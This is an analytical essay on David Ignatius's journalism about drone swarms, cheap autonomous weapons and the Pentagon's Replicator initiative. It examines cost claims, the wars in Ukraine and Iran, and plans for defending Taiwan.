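# David Ignatius on drone swarms, attritable autonomy and the Pentagon's Replicator initiative

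## Who Ignatius is, and what swarms, attritable weapons and Replicator are

David Ignatius writes about foreign affairs and national security for The Washington Post. He joined the paper in 1986, later served as its foreign editor, and has written a twice-weekly column since 1998, according to a profile on interviewer Charlie Rose's website. He previously covered the State Department, the CIA and the Middle East for The Wall Street Journal. As of late 2026, he still writes for the Post. RealClearPolitics' *Ukraine, Russia and the Need for De-Escalation* (2026) links to his November 19 column on American diplomacy over Ukraine and its race against drones.

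Ignatius has written repeatedly about drones for a decade. He argues that large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons able to steer themselves are changing what makes a military strong, and that the United States has been slow to buy them. He blames an attachment to what he calls legacy systems, the expensive crewed weapons, such as aircraft carriers and fighter jets, around which the country builds its forces. In August 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, announced a program called Replicator, based on much the same reasoning. Ignatius discussed it by name in a column of June 4, 2024, but he made most of his case before the program existed or without reference to it, so its success or failure would not settle whether he is right.

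### The column of February 2016

Ignatius began writing on this subject after interviewing Robert Work, who then held the post Hicks later filled, and General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They explained what the Pentagon called its "third offset strategy". HeraldNet carries his column under the title *U.S. military looks to go high-tech to deter Russia, China*. An offset is a technical lead that makes up for an opponent's strength elsewhere. During the Cold War, the United States answered Russian military advances with tactical nuclear weapons and later precision-guided conventional ones. By 2016, Russia and China had eroded that lead. Work listed Russian progress in automated battle networks, sensors, drones and jamming, and proposed to restore the American advantage with artificial intelligence and robots.

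The purpose was what Work called conventional deterrence. American forces would become strong enough to win a war without nuclear weapons, or at least to "inject enough uncertainty in the minds of the Russians and the Chinese". Doubt about winning a conventional war would give either government a reason not to start one.

Ignatius also reported that the Pentagon's 2017 budget set aside a combined $3 billion for "human-machine teaming" and drone swarming, a little over a quarter of an $11.2 billion package. The rest included $3 billion for weapons against threats such as a Chinese long-range attack on the US Navy, $3 billion for undersea systems, $1.7 billion for cyber and electronic tools built on artificial intelligence, and $500 million for war games and other tests. During the interview, Work held up a Perdix, a drone less than a foot long. The previous summer, it had flown in a tight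 grid with 25 others after a large plane released them.

In the column, Ignatius called the weapons "exotic" and compared the effort to Ronald Reagan's expensive "Star Wars" missile-defense program. He did not argue for them on the basis of low cost. He first presented the case for replacing a few costly machines with many inexpensive ones in 2018, drawing on Christian Brose, a Senate aide.

Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, replied on the national security site Lawfare the day the column appeared. He thought the new weapons would be useful and supported using the country's technological advantage, but he was less sure it would last: "I just hope we are able to maintain it." Ignatius's own reporting lends that doubt some support, since Work listed jamming among Russia's strengths. Jammers can target the data that drones have to exchange to cooperate.

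### Four terms

Newspapers often use "drone", "robot weapon" and "swarm" for the same thing. The arguments about cost, escalation and jamming depend on keeping them apart.

A person steers a remote-controlled drone over a communications link. An autonomous weapon can carry out some or all of its mission without a person steering it, which may include choosing the target. Autonomy comes in degrees, and software that only keeps a drone on course after it loses its signal has much less of it than software that decides what to hit. Peter Layton, a defense analyst at the Griffith Asia Institute in Australia, reserves "autonomous" for a robot that performs complex missions without human intervention. American policy regulates the use of force rather than steering. MeriTalk reported when Hicks was promoting Replicator that Pentagon guidelines call for "appropriate levels of human judgment" before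 any use of force, a phrase that does not specify how much judgment is appropriate.

"Attritable" comes from "attrition" and describes a system cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it in combat. The War Zone's *Replicator Is DoD's Big Play To Build Thousands Of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) adds that the system must also be capable enough to matter on the mission that may destroy it. Layton separates attritable systems, which can come home and fly again, from expendable ones, such as the Australian cardboard drones that attacked a Russian airbase in August 2023. No price marks the boundary, and this has caused some trouble. The Air Force came to prefer "affordable mass" because "attritable" suggested too much willingness to lose the aircraft. *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history by Hicks and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman, reports that when Pentagon leaders first met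 to plan Replicator, one of the armed services asked for a clear definition that would not conflict with its other modernization priorities.

A drone swarm is a set of drones that coordinate with one another and act as a group. Many drones launched at once are not a swarm unless they coordinate.

A Predator flying over Afghanistan with its pilot in Nevada is uncrewed, remote-controlled and able to kill. A single aircraft cannot be a swarm, and neither can several Predators with a pilot each. Klare (2023) makes the same distinction in *The Race to Amass the Most Drones Will Only Bring Us Closer*, noting that the Predators and Reapers of the war on terror cannot operate autonomously in swarms.

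A hundred quadcopters flown by a hundred pilots are massed remote control rather than a swarm, though they would look like a swarm from the ground and may well be attritable. Each responds only to its own pilot, and if one goes down, the other ninety-nine do not rearrange themselves unless their pilots talk to each other. The attack also needs a hundred trained people and a hundred working radio links. Much of what the press calls swarming is of this kind.

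The 26 Perdix drones come closest to a swarm, though their tight grid is weak evidence. Drones in a swarm change their behavior in response to one another, but each drone in the grid could have been following a path programmed in advance, as in a light show. Better evidence came from a larger test in October 2016, when three Navy fighters released 103 Perdix over China Lake, California. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Announces Successful Micro-Drone Demonstration*, William Roper, the head of the office that ran the test, said the drones were "not pre-programmed synchronized individuals". They shared their decisions, had no leader, and adapted when a drone joined or dropped out. That is a swarm by any reasonable definition, and the earlier grid of 26 probably worked the same way. Perdix was also attritable, since its makers used only commercial components and the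 Pentagon hoped to produce it in batches of up to 1,000. The announcement describes teamwork in flight but no attack, so the test showed autonomous drones but not autonomous weapons. Roper said that humans would always stay in the loop.

### What Hicks announced

Hicks presented Replicator on August 28, 2023, at a National Defense Industrial Association conference in Washington. The goal was to put thousands of attritable autonomous systems into service "in multiple domains" (air, land, sea and space) within 18 to 24 months. The deadline, counted from the speech, fell between the end of February and the end of August 2025.

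Hicks said China's biggest advantage was mass: "more ships, more missiles, more people". American planners worried most about a war over Taiwan, where, as Layton points out, geography makes the imbalance worse because China could bring far more forces to bear than the distant United States. Matching China ship for ship would cost too much. Uncrewed systems cost less, put fewer people in danger, and take less time to change or improve, so the United States could use them to build a mass of its own that would be "harder to plan for, harder to hit, harder to beat". As with Work's offset, the aim was to prevent a war. Hicks wanted China's leaders to consider the risks of aggression every day and conclude that "today is not the day".

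She wanted to speed up a slow shift toward platforms that are "small, smart, cheap, and many", The War Zone reported, but she expected Americans to go on benefiting from ones that are "large, exquisite, expensive, and few" and did not propose to scrap the carriers. The drones in the program she announced had to be attritable and autonomous, but they did not have to swarm, and thousands of them could meet the goal without ever coordinating. Michael O'Hanlon, opening a discussion at Brookings (2025), described systems that might operate as swarms or individually.

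Nine days later Hicks explained how Replicator would work, in a speech summarized in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023). She said it would bridge the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and its purchase in large numbers, without a new bureaucracy or a request for new money in fiscal 2024. The Pentagon would use existing funds and authority, and its leaders would clear the obstacles themselves. Hicks and Sherman give another motive that has little to do with Taiwan. The Chinese company DJI had almost cornered the market for small drones and many of their parts, and a large American order might create a domestic industry.

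Unusually, Hicks announced the goal before anyone had selected the systems. She told only a small group about the plan before the speech so that opponents inside the Pentagon could not weaken or delay it. Her team also thought that making the intent and timetable public while keeping the details secret would help deterrence. Within days, Chinese state television ran a segment on Replicator that included a hologram of Hicks.

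Klare, a longtime critic of Pentagon policy, disputed the premise that large numbers of drones would favor the United States. He pointed out that the Pentagon's own 2022 report on China's military described Chinese work on drones that could swarm. If both countries build them, China's advantage in numbers may return in a new form. Hicks's answer was American ingenuity, which she said China could never "blunt, steal, or copy". That is a hope about people, and it doesn't settle whether American factories can outproduce Chinese ones.

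### How Ignatius gets his material

Ignatius relies on access to officials, reformers and companies, and he usually tells the reader how a conversation came about. In a 2016 column he also named a motive of the people he was interviewing: "The game partly is about messaging the Russians and Chinese." Until a few months earlier, he wrote, the subject had been among the military's most secret research. The column gave readers an early look at a real test and gave Work a way to send a message to Moscow and Beijing. But everyone quoted in it worked for the Pentagon or advised it, and none of them doubts that the machines will perform.

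His August 2018 column, *China mastering cyber tech while we build carriers*, came out of a meeting of the Aspen Strategy Group, where current and former security officials gather each summer with a few journalists. Any bias here ran in the opposite direction, because the participants wanted to alarm the country about China. Ignatius passed on their message that this was a "Sputnik moment". He also covered a paper by Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, who warned that weapons driven by artificial intelligence would bring accidents and a loss of control. Ignatius's access did not exclude all dissent, but it favored dissenters who were at the meeting.

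The reporting from Ukraine relies more heavily on a single company, Palantir, an American firm that sells software combining satellite images and other intelligence to help soldiers find targets. A Palantir team in Kyiv demonstrated its technology to Ignatius, with the approval of the chief executive, Alex Karp, for *How the algorithm tipped the balance in Ukraine*, published in The Washington Post in December 2022. He returned in the spring of 2024 and wrote that he had "traveled here with a team from Palantir", in a column reposted in Low (2024), *How Ukraine's Tech Army Is Taking the Fight To Russia*. Few reporters get that close to such systems. But the drone attack he watched on that second trip, weaving between Russian air defenses and jammers to its target, was a simulation that a Palantir engineer started with a keystroke. It showed what the software is for, but not how often real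 drones get through. The production figures in the same column came from the head of the company that makes the drones.

In his blog post *The market for battlefield intelligence* (2022), the economist Alvin Roth recommended Ignatius's column from that year for its account of how much battlefield data now comes from commercial sources, but said it "reads partly like an ad from Palantir". CounterPunch's *The Washington Post’s Ignatius, Always Optimistic on Trump’s “Peace” Plans* (2025) more broadly accuses Ignatius of echoing the administration's optimism about one peace plan after another. That charge concerns diplomacy and applies poorly to his columns on weapons, where he has said for years that the Pentagon is failing. His more likely fault in those columns is trusting too much in the people who offer a remedy.

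When Ignatius quoted Christian Brose in August 2018, Brose was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee and was not selling drones. He left the Senate that September, and by late November he was joining Anduril, a young company that makes autonomous weapons, according to Defense News' *McCain’s staff director to lead strategy for Silicon Valley tech firm Anduril* (2018). U.S. Congress' *Witness Biographies* (2020) lists him as the company's head of strategy in February 2020. Three months later, Ignatius devoted a column to Brose's book *The Kill Chain*, which argues for many cheap autonomous weapons. In that column, The Washington Post's *Think we have military primacy over China?* (2020), he introduced Brose as a former Senate staff director and adviser to John McCain but did not mention Anduril. He also complained that the new robots "don't have a lobby" to rival the big contractors'.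 Brose is now Anduril's president, where his duties include overseeing government relations, and is himself a member of the Aspen Strategy Group, according to CEPA's *Christian Brose*.

The omission matters because the column did not tell readers that Brose, whose book Ignatius called a "fire alarm in the night", stood to gain if the Pentagon took his advice, though his job was no secret by then. His financial interest does not make the advice wrong. He argued the same thing before he had the job, and the two drones that Ignatius singled out for praise in 2020 came from other manufacturers, Kratos and Boeing. But it is a good reason to check the prices against sources that have no financial interest in the sales.

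## Cost: many cheap drones instead of a few expensive weapons

Ignatius made his case about cost in two columns, and both rest on Brose's work. In August 2018 Ignatius asked whether the Pentagon, which plans its shipbuilding thirty years ahead, would still be launching aircraft carriers in 2048. In the column that The Washington Post published on May 12, 2020, he reviewed Brose's *The Kill Chain*. The title is a military term for seeing a threat and acting quickly to stop it, a job that Brose thinks the United States lost sight of while it polished its existing ships and aircraft. Together the two columns make an argument with four premises:

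1. American forces lose nearly every war game against China.
2. Carriers, forward bases and refueling tankers cannot survive near China's coast.
3. Large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons could deny China military dominance.
4. Habit and congressional interests keep the Pentagon buying the old weapons.

If all four claims are true, the United States should buy many cheap machines instead of a few expensive ones. That conclusion depends mostly on the claim about cheap autonomous weapons, because American forces could lose every war game, and Congress could be as stubborn as Ignatius believes, even if drones were no better than the weapons they would replace.

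### Why the present forces lose

Brose wrote of the previous decade's war games, "We have lost almost every single time." Clint Hinote, an Air Force lieutenant general who spent years working on air power in the Pacific, gave a similar account in RAND's *Can Cheap Drones Be the Answer to Tensions in the Taiwan Strait?* (2023), saying, "Not only were we losing the wargames, we were losing the wargames faster." The agreement of two insiders is decent evidence that these losses occurred, but neither man gives the scenarios or explains what counted as a loss. Planners also often use games to look for weaknesses, so repeated losses are not a forecast of how a real war would end.

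Brose describes how the defeats unfold. China disables American spy and communications satellites at once, and its missiles swamp the bases in Guam and Japan. The carriers sail away to escape attack. F-35 fighters can't reach their targets because China shoots down the tankers that refuel them. China can do this without matching the American fleet, using precision weapons such as the DF-21, a ballistic missile designed to hit ships.

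The 2026 war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran supports the part of the argument about bases. A Pentagon watchdog found that Iranian strikes damaged hundreds of American military and diplomatic buildings and dozens of aircraft, Marine Corps Times reported. China has a much stronger missile force than Iran.

Carriers are harder to target than airfields because they move. DSIAC's *Why China Can't Target U.S. Aircraft Carriers* (2019) presents the Navy's view. Admiral John Richardson, then finishing his term as the Navy's top officer, said the service was less vulnerable than at any time since the Second World War. He had an interest in defending the Navy, and no war with China has tested his claim or Brose's.

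Ignatius also put submarines on his 2018 list of legacy weapons, but they are an exception to the premise that crewed, extremely expensive weapons are easy to find. Defense officials value attack submarines for their ability to evade China's defenses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026).

Ignatius supported the claim about habit and politics with several examples. Congress refused to let the Pentagon retire a carrier in 2019. Manufacturers build parts of the F-35 in every state, which gives every senator a reason to protect it. The Army spent $18 billion on Future Combat Systems, a failed attempt to link its weapons. He also repeated Brose's calculation that only .006 percent of an initial $74 billion request for new defense spending was for science and technology. That would be about $4.4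 million, which is so small that the percentage probably has a misplaced decimal point.

Congress's recent record is mixed. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon proposed reducing or ending funds for the crewed Black Hawk helicopter, but the House Appropriations Committee voted to buy more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Ignatius complained about this kind of decision. The Senate Armed Services Committee, however, cut $1 billion from a proposed battleship and added money for 3,000 low-cost cruise missiles. The Pentagon itself asked for $4.6 billion for new carriers and more than ten times as much for autonomous warfare.

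### The two price comparisons

Ignatius gave two examples of what the money could buy instead. The XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet-powered drone made by Kratos, was "nearly as capable as a fighter" and cost about 45 times less than an F-35. The Orca, a large robot submarine made by Boeing, cost 300 times less than a $3.2 billion Virginia-class attack submarine.

The first ratio depends on a price that Kratos hoped to reach. In October 2019 Lockheed Martin agreed to sell F-35As, the standard version, for $77.9 million each, according to Aero Corner. Dividing that by 45 gives $1.7 million per Valkyrie, slightly below Kratos's goal of $2 million for large orders. Actual prices were higher. In The War Zone's *Marine XQ-58 Valkyries Will Be Electronic Warfare Platforms For F-35s*, Kratos chief executive Eric DeMarco quoted about $6.5 million each for a small production run. In 2024 he put the price at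 about $5.5 million, including launch and support equipment, and estimated $4 million each for an order of 100 of a newer version. In The War Zone's *XQ-58 Valkyrie Drone Family Has Grown To Five Variants*, he blamed inflation and design changes for the missed goal.

The Valkyrie prices come from its manufacturer, and the F-35 prices come from the Pentagon. Breaking Defense's *F-35 costs jump in latest production lots* gives $82.5 million for an F-35A under the contracts that began in 2023, and $92 million for the next two batches. At $82.5 million, an F-35A costs 15 times as much as a $5.5 million Valkyrie, and about 21 times as much as one bought in an order of 100. At $92 million, the latter ratio rises to 23. Ignatius therefore overstated the gap by a factor of two or three, but 15 to 1 is still very large.

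The phrase "nearly as capable" is a bigger problem. The Valkyrie cruises at about three-quarters of the speed of sound and weighs at most 6,000 pounds at launch. The Marines first planned to use it for electronic warfare alongside their F-35s. In August 2025 they chose it as their first drone wingman, with an initial award of $231 million, according to Shephard Media's *Northrop Grumman and Kratos team up to develop US Marine Corps CCA*. A wingman helps a fighter rather than replacing it. Drones also tend to cost more as they take over more of a fighter's work. Secretary Frank Kendall put the price of the wingman the Air Force wanted at $25 million to $30 million, according to *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. That is about a third of the price of an F-35.

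The F-35's purchase price understates the cost of having one ready to fly. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the share of time an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67 percent in 2021 to 44 percent in 2025, while upkeep costs rose. At the 2025 rate, the Pentagon has to buy more than two jets, for over $200 million, to have one ready on an average day.

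The submarine ratio implies a price of about $10.7 million for an Orca. Ignatius did not say where the figure came from, and it should be treated as unchecked. The submarine price in the comparison is out of date, as the Congressional Research Service now puts a Virginia-class boat at about $5.0 billion when the Navy buys two a year. These submarines gather intelligence, land special forces, fire cruise missiles at targets on land, lay mines, and hunt ships and other submarines. The ratio would measure a saving only if a group of Orcas could do the same work. The production record supports a better argument, which Ignatius did not make. Since 2022, American shipyards have completed only 1.1 to 1.2 Virginia-class submarines a year, however many Congress pays for. A cheaper boat that other factories could build would add to the fleet sooner.

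### Price per drone and cost per target

Even an accurate price list would not show which weapon is the better buy, because a commander wants destroyed targets and not drones. The simplest correction is:

cost per target = price of one drone ÷ chance that one drone destroys its target

Suppose a drone costs $2,000 and destroys its target one time in ten. Destroying one target then takes ten drones on average, which cost $20,000. But if each drone's chance is independent of the others, ten drones have only a 65 percent chance of destroying a given target, and a commander who wants to be 90 percent sure has to send 22, which cost $44,000.

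The Shahed is an Iranian-designed drone that Russia also builds and fires at Ukraine. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* puts its price at $35,000 and finds that it hits its target less than 10 percent of the time, which CSIS calculates as roughly $350,000 per target struck. The Shahed is still the most cost-effective munition Russia uses for long-range strikes, so Ignatius's general point about cheap weapons holds even when the misses are counted.

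Both numbers in the formula are uncertain, however. Phenomenal World (2026) notes that dozens of articles repeat a price of $20,000 to $50,000 with little evidence, and that an analyst who inspected the parts of a captured Shahed put it closer to $80,000. Hit rates vary even more. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found rates as low as 5 percent and, on August 9, 2025, as high as 66 percent. At $35,000 a drone, each hit would cost between about $53,000 and $700,000. The lowest rates came in some of the largest and deepest raids, so a bigger salvo won't necessarily do proportionally more damage.

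The formula also leaves out the value of drones that miss. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* explains that drones that never arrive still use up interceptors and force the defender to protect a wider area. A hit by a Shahed's 40-kilogram warhead is also worth less than a hit by a large missile if the target is a warship or a bunker.

### Patriots against Shaheds in the Iran war

Military planners usually measure the defender's costs with the cost-exchange ratio, which divides what the defender spends to stop an attack by what the attacker spends to make it. Max Boot's *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the figures that made the ratio famous in 2026. Iran fired thousands of Shaheds at about $35,000 each. The United States and its partners fired Patriot missiles at $3.4 million each and THAAD missiles, which they normally use against ballistic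 missiles, at $12.7 million each. Using one Patriot against one Shahed gives a ratio of about 97 to 1, and using one THAAD gives about 363 to 1.

The defenders fired more than 1,700 Patriot missiles, worth about $5.8 billion, in the first 16 days. Iran was also firing missiles, so that whole sum shouldn't be compared with the price of the drones. The rate of use may matter more than the money. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $13.96 billion for 3,203 of the newest Patriot missiles, or about $4.4 million each. At the pace of those 16 days, they would last about a month. Most of the requested money also depends on a special budget bill outside the normal defense appropriations.

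Whether firing the Patriot was a mistake depends on the value of what it protected, not just the 97-to-1 price ratio. Suppose a Shahed is heading for a parked F-35 worth $92 million, and a $3.4 million Patriot has an assumed 90 percent chance of stopping it. The shot pays for itself if the drone has more than about a 4 percent chance of destroying the jet. If the drone were heading for a barracks, nobody would compare prices before firing. The main drawback of the shot is that the missile is no longer available when a ballistic missile arrives, which a cheap interceptor could not stop.

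A defender can also change the cost ratio. Before the war, Boot writes, the United States had fielded no low-cost drone defenses. The Gulf states then turned to Ukraine, whose interceptor drones cost as little as $1,000 and help it shoot down more than 90 percent of Russia's Shaheds. At that price, the defender spends about three cents for each dollar the attacker spends. The cost ratio should therefore worry advocates of cheap attack drones as well as owners of Patriots. If China defends its ships with cheap interceptors, American or Taiwanese drones will cost far more than the interceptors used against them, as Russia's now do.

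Boot draws a conclusion close to Ignatius's, that the United States should spend more on drones and less on tanks, F-35s and surface ships, but his own evidence is less one-sided. In the first month, American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran with little risk to American personnel, many of them with expensive precision weapons. But those weapons ran out, and the Army used its entire stock of one new missile. The shortage is a strong argument for buying cheaper munitions in bulk, but a weaker one for giving up the aircraft and ships that launch them.

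### The test case: Taiwan

Iran could harass American bases, but Ignatius had in mind a war with China, most likely over Taiwan. The best-known plan for using cheap drones there comes from Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific. "I want to turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape," he told Josh Rogin, Ignatius's fellow columnist at The Washington Post, in June 2024. The Taipei Times reported on the interview at the time.

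Paparo wanted drones to support the fleet rather than replace it. They would make the invaders miserable for a month, "which buys me the time for the rest of everything", including the carriers, submarines and fighters. Hinote's simulations gave drones a similar role. He imagined a network of small drones, at about $500,000 each, that would watch the strait and pass targets to the ships, submarines and aircraft carrying the weapons. China would have to ignore the drones or shoot them down with missiles that cost several times as much.

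Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, turn the slogan into a detailed plan and hand it to a different army. American forces would start far away and need long-range drones, which cost more, so they could afford fewer of them. Taiwan's troops would already be there. The authors divide the approach to the island into four layers:

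- From 80 to 40 kilometers out, long-range attack drones, robot boats, underwater drones and anti-ship missiles break up the fleet and drain its supply of interceptors.
- From 40 to 5 kilometers, sea mines slow the landing craft and force them into predictable lanes, where groups of 15 to 20 drones attack them from several directions.
- Over the last 5 kilometers, crews on shore who can see the boats fire rockets, short-range missiles and small drones.
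- On the beach, more mines and small drones pin down the troops who get ashore.

The plan exploits the limited number of troops China's navy can land at once. One estimate is 19,000 per trip, whereas the Allies landed 156,115 in Normandy on the first day. Each ship would have to cross many times, so damaging one early would prevent many later deliveries. Because China would jam radio and satellite signals, the outer weapons would attack any ship their own sensors detected, without further orders.

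Pettyjohn and Campbell also estimate that a raid by a hundred drones similar to the Shahed would hit only two or three ships, but that adding 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles would raise the total to about ten. The defenders would still be busy with the drones when the faster missiles arrived. At $35,000 each, the hundred drones would cost $3.5 million, or less than $2 million per ship hit. That is cheap, but their warheads would probably not sink a ship, and China has more than 140 major surface warships. At the same hit rate, getting ten hits from drones alone would take about 330 to 500 of them in the air together. A defender may have only a few hours to stop a landing, so time can be a tighter limit than money. The mixed raid is therefore a better guide than Ignatius's choice between cheap and exquisite weapons.

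Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, thinks the enthusiasm for drones is a mistake. In *America's Drone Delusion* (2025), he grants that small drones have transformed infantry fighting, but argues that they did so under conditions a Pacific war would not repeat: a thinly held land front of more than 600 miles, no control of the air by either side, and two armies that had lost the ability to maneuver on a large scale. Many Western start-ups' drones failed in Ukraine because of jamming and hard weather. Bronk also points out that China, despite having the world's largest drone industry, is giving priority to crewed aircraft, large warships and advanced missiles. He fears that the United States will lose its slim lead in those weapons.

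China's purchases weaken Ignatius's argument. He wrote in 2018 that Beijing was happy to let Americans go on building carriers while it developed ways to disable them, but China has also built carriers of its own. Still, its choices don't settle what Taiwan should buy, because an invader needs ships and control of the air to carry an army across the water and supply it, while the defender only has to stop that. Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan also answers part of Bronk's objection about geography. It uses the short-range drones of the Ukrainian front only for the last few kilometers, where the distances are similar, and larger machines in the outer zone. Robot boats have a precedent in the Black Sea, where Ukraine used them to sink large Russian warships. Bronk's objection is much stronger against an American version of the plan, since American drones would have to cover Pacific distances.

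Wes Hutto, who teaches strategy at an Air Force school, raises a different doubt, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute. He calls the plan "creative and brilliant" as an operation but thinks Taiwan will never carry it out. He argues that Taiwan's military keeps buying fighters and submarines to show the world that Taiwan is a state like any other. It has over a hundred F-16s and fewer than fifty medium-altitude, long-endurance drones. Taiwan's main parties disagree about whether China is a threat, and a public that remembers martial law may not want to live in a heavily fortified country. Surveys also link people's willingness to fight to their confidence in the military, which a sudden change of weapons might shake, though Hutto admits the surveys do not prove this. He concludes that the island still needs a clear American commitment, including resources to supply the drones.

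Much of this criticism of Taiwan is the same as Ignatius's complaint about the Pentagon. Pettyjohn and Campbell concede a good deal of it. They describe a Taiwanese military short of people, training and doctrine, and they note that about NT$900 billion of a proposed NT$1.25 trillion special budget would go to American systems. They propose steady orders for local drone makers, partnerships with European firms, and regular sessions in which soldiers and engineers try out tactics together. Those remedies would take time. Taiwan can make 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year and wants to reach 180,000 by 2028, while Ukraine makes millions. Taiwan also has to avoid Chinese parts, which raises the price of every drone it builds.

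## Autonomy and escalation: what he concluded from Ukraine

In Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan for Taiwan, the weapons farthest from shore would pick out ships by themselves, because China would jam the signals a pilot needs. Ignatius encountered the same problem in Ukraine, where he reported repeatedly between 2022 and 2026, often alongside people from Palantir. His early columns described software that helped officers choose targets, and by 2026 he was writing about interceptors that would have to act faster than any officer could.

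### From a map on a laptop to automatic interceptors

In his two-part series of December 2022, Ignatius wrote about information and hardly mentioned autonomous weapons. In the first part, in The Washington Post, two Ukrainian officers showed him a digital map of the front at Bakhmut. It combined commercial satellite images, the heat of artillery fire, and a picture of a Russian tank that a spy had uploaded. In a working command post, the officers could have used the program to assign a missile, gun or armed drone to a target, and then drones could have checked the damage. People still made the choices, and Ignatius wrote, "It's not an automated battlefield."

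Ignatius concluded that Russia "probably cannot win this war" and that China should think twice about attacking Taiwan. Russia has not won, but the Ukrainian technical lead that had made him confident shrank quickly. In 2022 he reported that Russia had tried to build tools like Ukraine's with little success. By the spring of 2024 he found Russia "nearly as adept at innovation as Ukraine". His inference about Taiwan is weaker. Ukraine's system relied on commercial satellites and on Starlink, the satellite internet network owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Brose's account of a Pacific war, which Ignatius praised in 2020, begins with China disabling American satellites.

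In the spring of 2024, Ignatius wrote about the drones themselves. Ukraine could by then plot routes around Russian defenses in moments, and he expected it to put artificial intelligence on the drones next. In a June 2025 column, he wrote about Ukraine's covert attacks inside Russia. A January 2026 column, reposted in Low (2026), *Ukraine, Palantir Partner On "Unconquerable" War-Changing AI Air Defense*, covered air defense. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defense minister, had just signed an agreement with Palantir to build a "Dataroom". It would use four years of sensor data and images to train software that predicts Russian attacks and guides cheap autonomous interceptors against them.

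Ignatius wrote that if the plan worked, Ukraine would have the framework of a nationwide system within six months. That period ended in July, and by then Fedorov had lost his job, according to *Ukraine's Game of Drones*. In June, Aloian, who was developing similar ideas, still described an automated network to Defense One (2026) as something for "one day".

### How a lost signal leads to autonomy

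A remote-controlled drone needs a link to receive the pilot's commands and send back video. Many drones also use satellite signals to fix their position. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies. Once the noise drowns out the signal, the pilot loses the video and the drone drifts, crashes or turns back.

The simplest remedy is to fly around the jammers. In the column that Low reposted, Ignatius described how Palantir's software plans such a route. It draws air defenses as tall cylinders and jammers as jagged fences, adds the wind and any high buildings, and plots a path through the gaps. But the defender will put jammers around the most valuable targets, so even a drone on a carefully planned route will have to fly through jamming on the last stretch.

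Engineers can deal with that stretch by moving navigation onto the drone. A camera compares the ground below with a stored map, which lets the drone hold its course without any outside signal. Ignatius called this "virtual mapping". The drone also needs software that recognizes targets, because a truck may have moved since the planners last saw it. Specialists call software that runs on the weapon "AI at the edge". In 2024, about half a dozen companies in Ukraine were trying to make it cheap enough for thousands of drones.

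Recognition software can keep a drone pointed at a tank that a pilot selected before losing the link, or it can search an area and attack whatever looks like a tank. The engineering is similar, but in the second case no person has chosen that particular tank. Cory Alpert writes in The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) that Ukraine reportedly used autonomous Hornet drones in June 2026 to hit supply routes around Mariupol "without human intervention". He adds that the drones were programmed to lock on to targets, which leaves it unclear how much people had decided beforehand.

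Jamming makes autonomy attractive, but armies have other ways to overcome it. Some Ukrainian units went back to steering drones through a wire, which no jammer can block. Russian pilots used Starlink. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that when Ukraine managed to restrict Russia's use of Starlink in February 2026, it became clear that these pilots had been flying drones by live video at ranges once associated only with strategic weapons. Remote control had reached much farther than an argument from jamming would suggest, but it then failed because an outsider could switch off the link.

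Speed is a separate reason for autonomy, and it would apply even if radio links never failed. Ignatius wrote in January 2026 that Ukraine's defenses must respond "more quickly than humans could".

### The numbers in 2024 and in 2026

Giorgi Tskhakaia, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, gave Ignatius most of the 2024 figures. Each side had nearly 3,000 drones in the air on any given day, and the number of Ukrainian drone companies had grown from seven to nearly 300 in 18 months. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs the Ukrainian technology incubator Brave1, said there were 500 by January 2026. He counted seven companies when the war began and 70 a year later. By his count, the growth to 300 took about two years rather than 18 months.

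President Volodymyr Zelensky pledged a million drones for 2024, and by 2026 Ukraine was making several million a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukraine also had more short-range drones at the front than Russia.

Drones were already very cheap in 2024. The Bayonet, a wooden drone that carries seven pounds of explosives about 30 miles, cost about $2,000, and its maker hoped to halve that. Another group sold small drones, piloted through a video headset, for less than $500. In 2026 Ignatius paid more attention to the price of defense. The Octopus interceptor costs a few thousand dollars, and Ukrainian officials told him it could reliably hit Shaheds costing much more.

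Drones and countermeasures are also changing faster. In 2024 a Palantir engineer said the technology changed every few months. Two years later, in a column reposted in Low (2026), *Ukraine Took Russia's Best Punch. Now It's Hitting Back. Harder*, a representative of the Azov Brigade described monthly updates to drones and jammers. He credited drones with 92 percent of the brigade's target kills and artillery with 3 percent. He was speaking at a forum that Ignatius compared to a sales conference, but Hrytseniuk gave a similar figure for the whole country, nearly 90 percent of strikes.

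Russia's attacks have grown too. Boot (2026), in *How Ukrainian drones paralyze the Russian invasion*, reports nearly 1,000 Shaheds in one 24-hour period in March. Oleksandr Yarmak, who created a Ukrainian air-defense brigade, told the April forum that Ukraine was stopping 70 percent of Russia's drone attacks and hoped to pass 90 percent by the end of the year. Boot, writing about the Iran war, had put the share of Shaheds stopped at more than 90 percent. Officials may be counting different things, but at Yarmak's rate about 300 drones in a raid of 1,000 would get through.

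### Taiwan would need more autonomy than Ukraine has

The Belfer Center's 2025 report *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* extends the argument about jamming to the Pacific. It argues that American forces would need fully autonomous weapons to defend Taiwan because communications there may be impossible. It also predicts that weapons without full autonomy will become less useful as defenses against drones improve.

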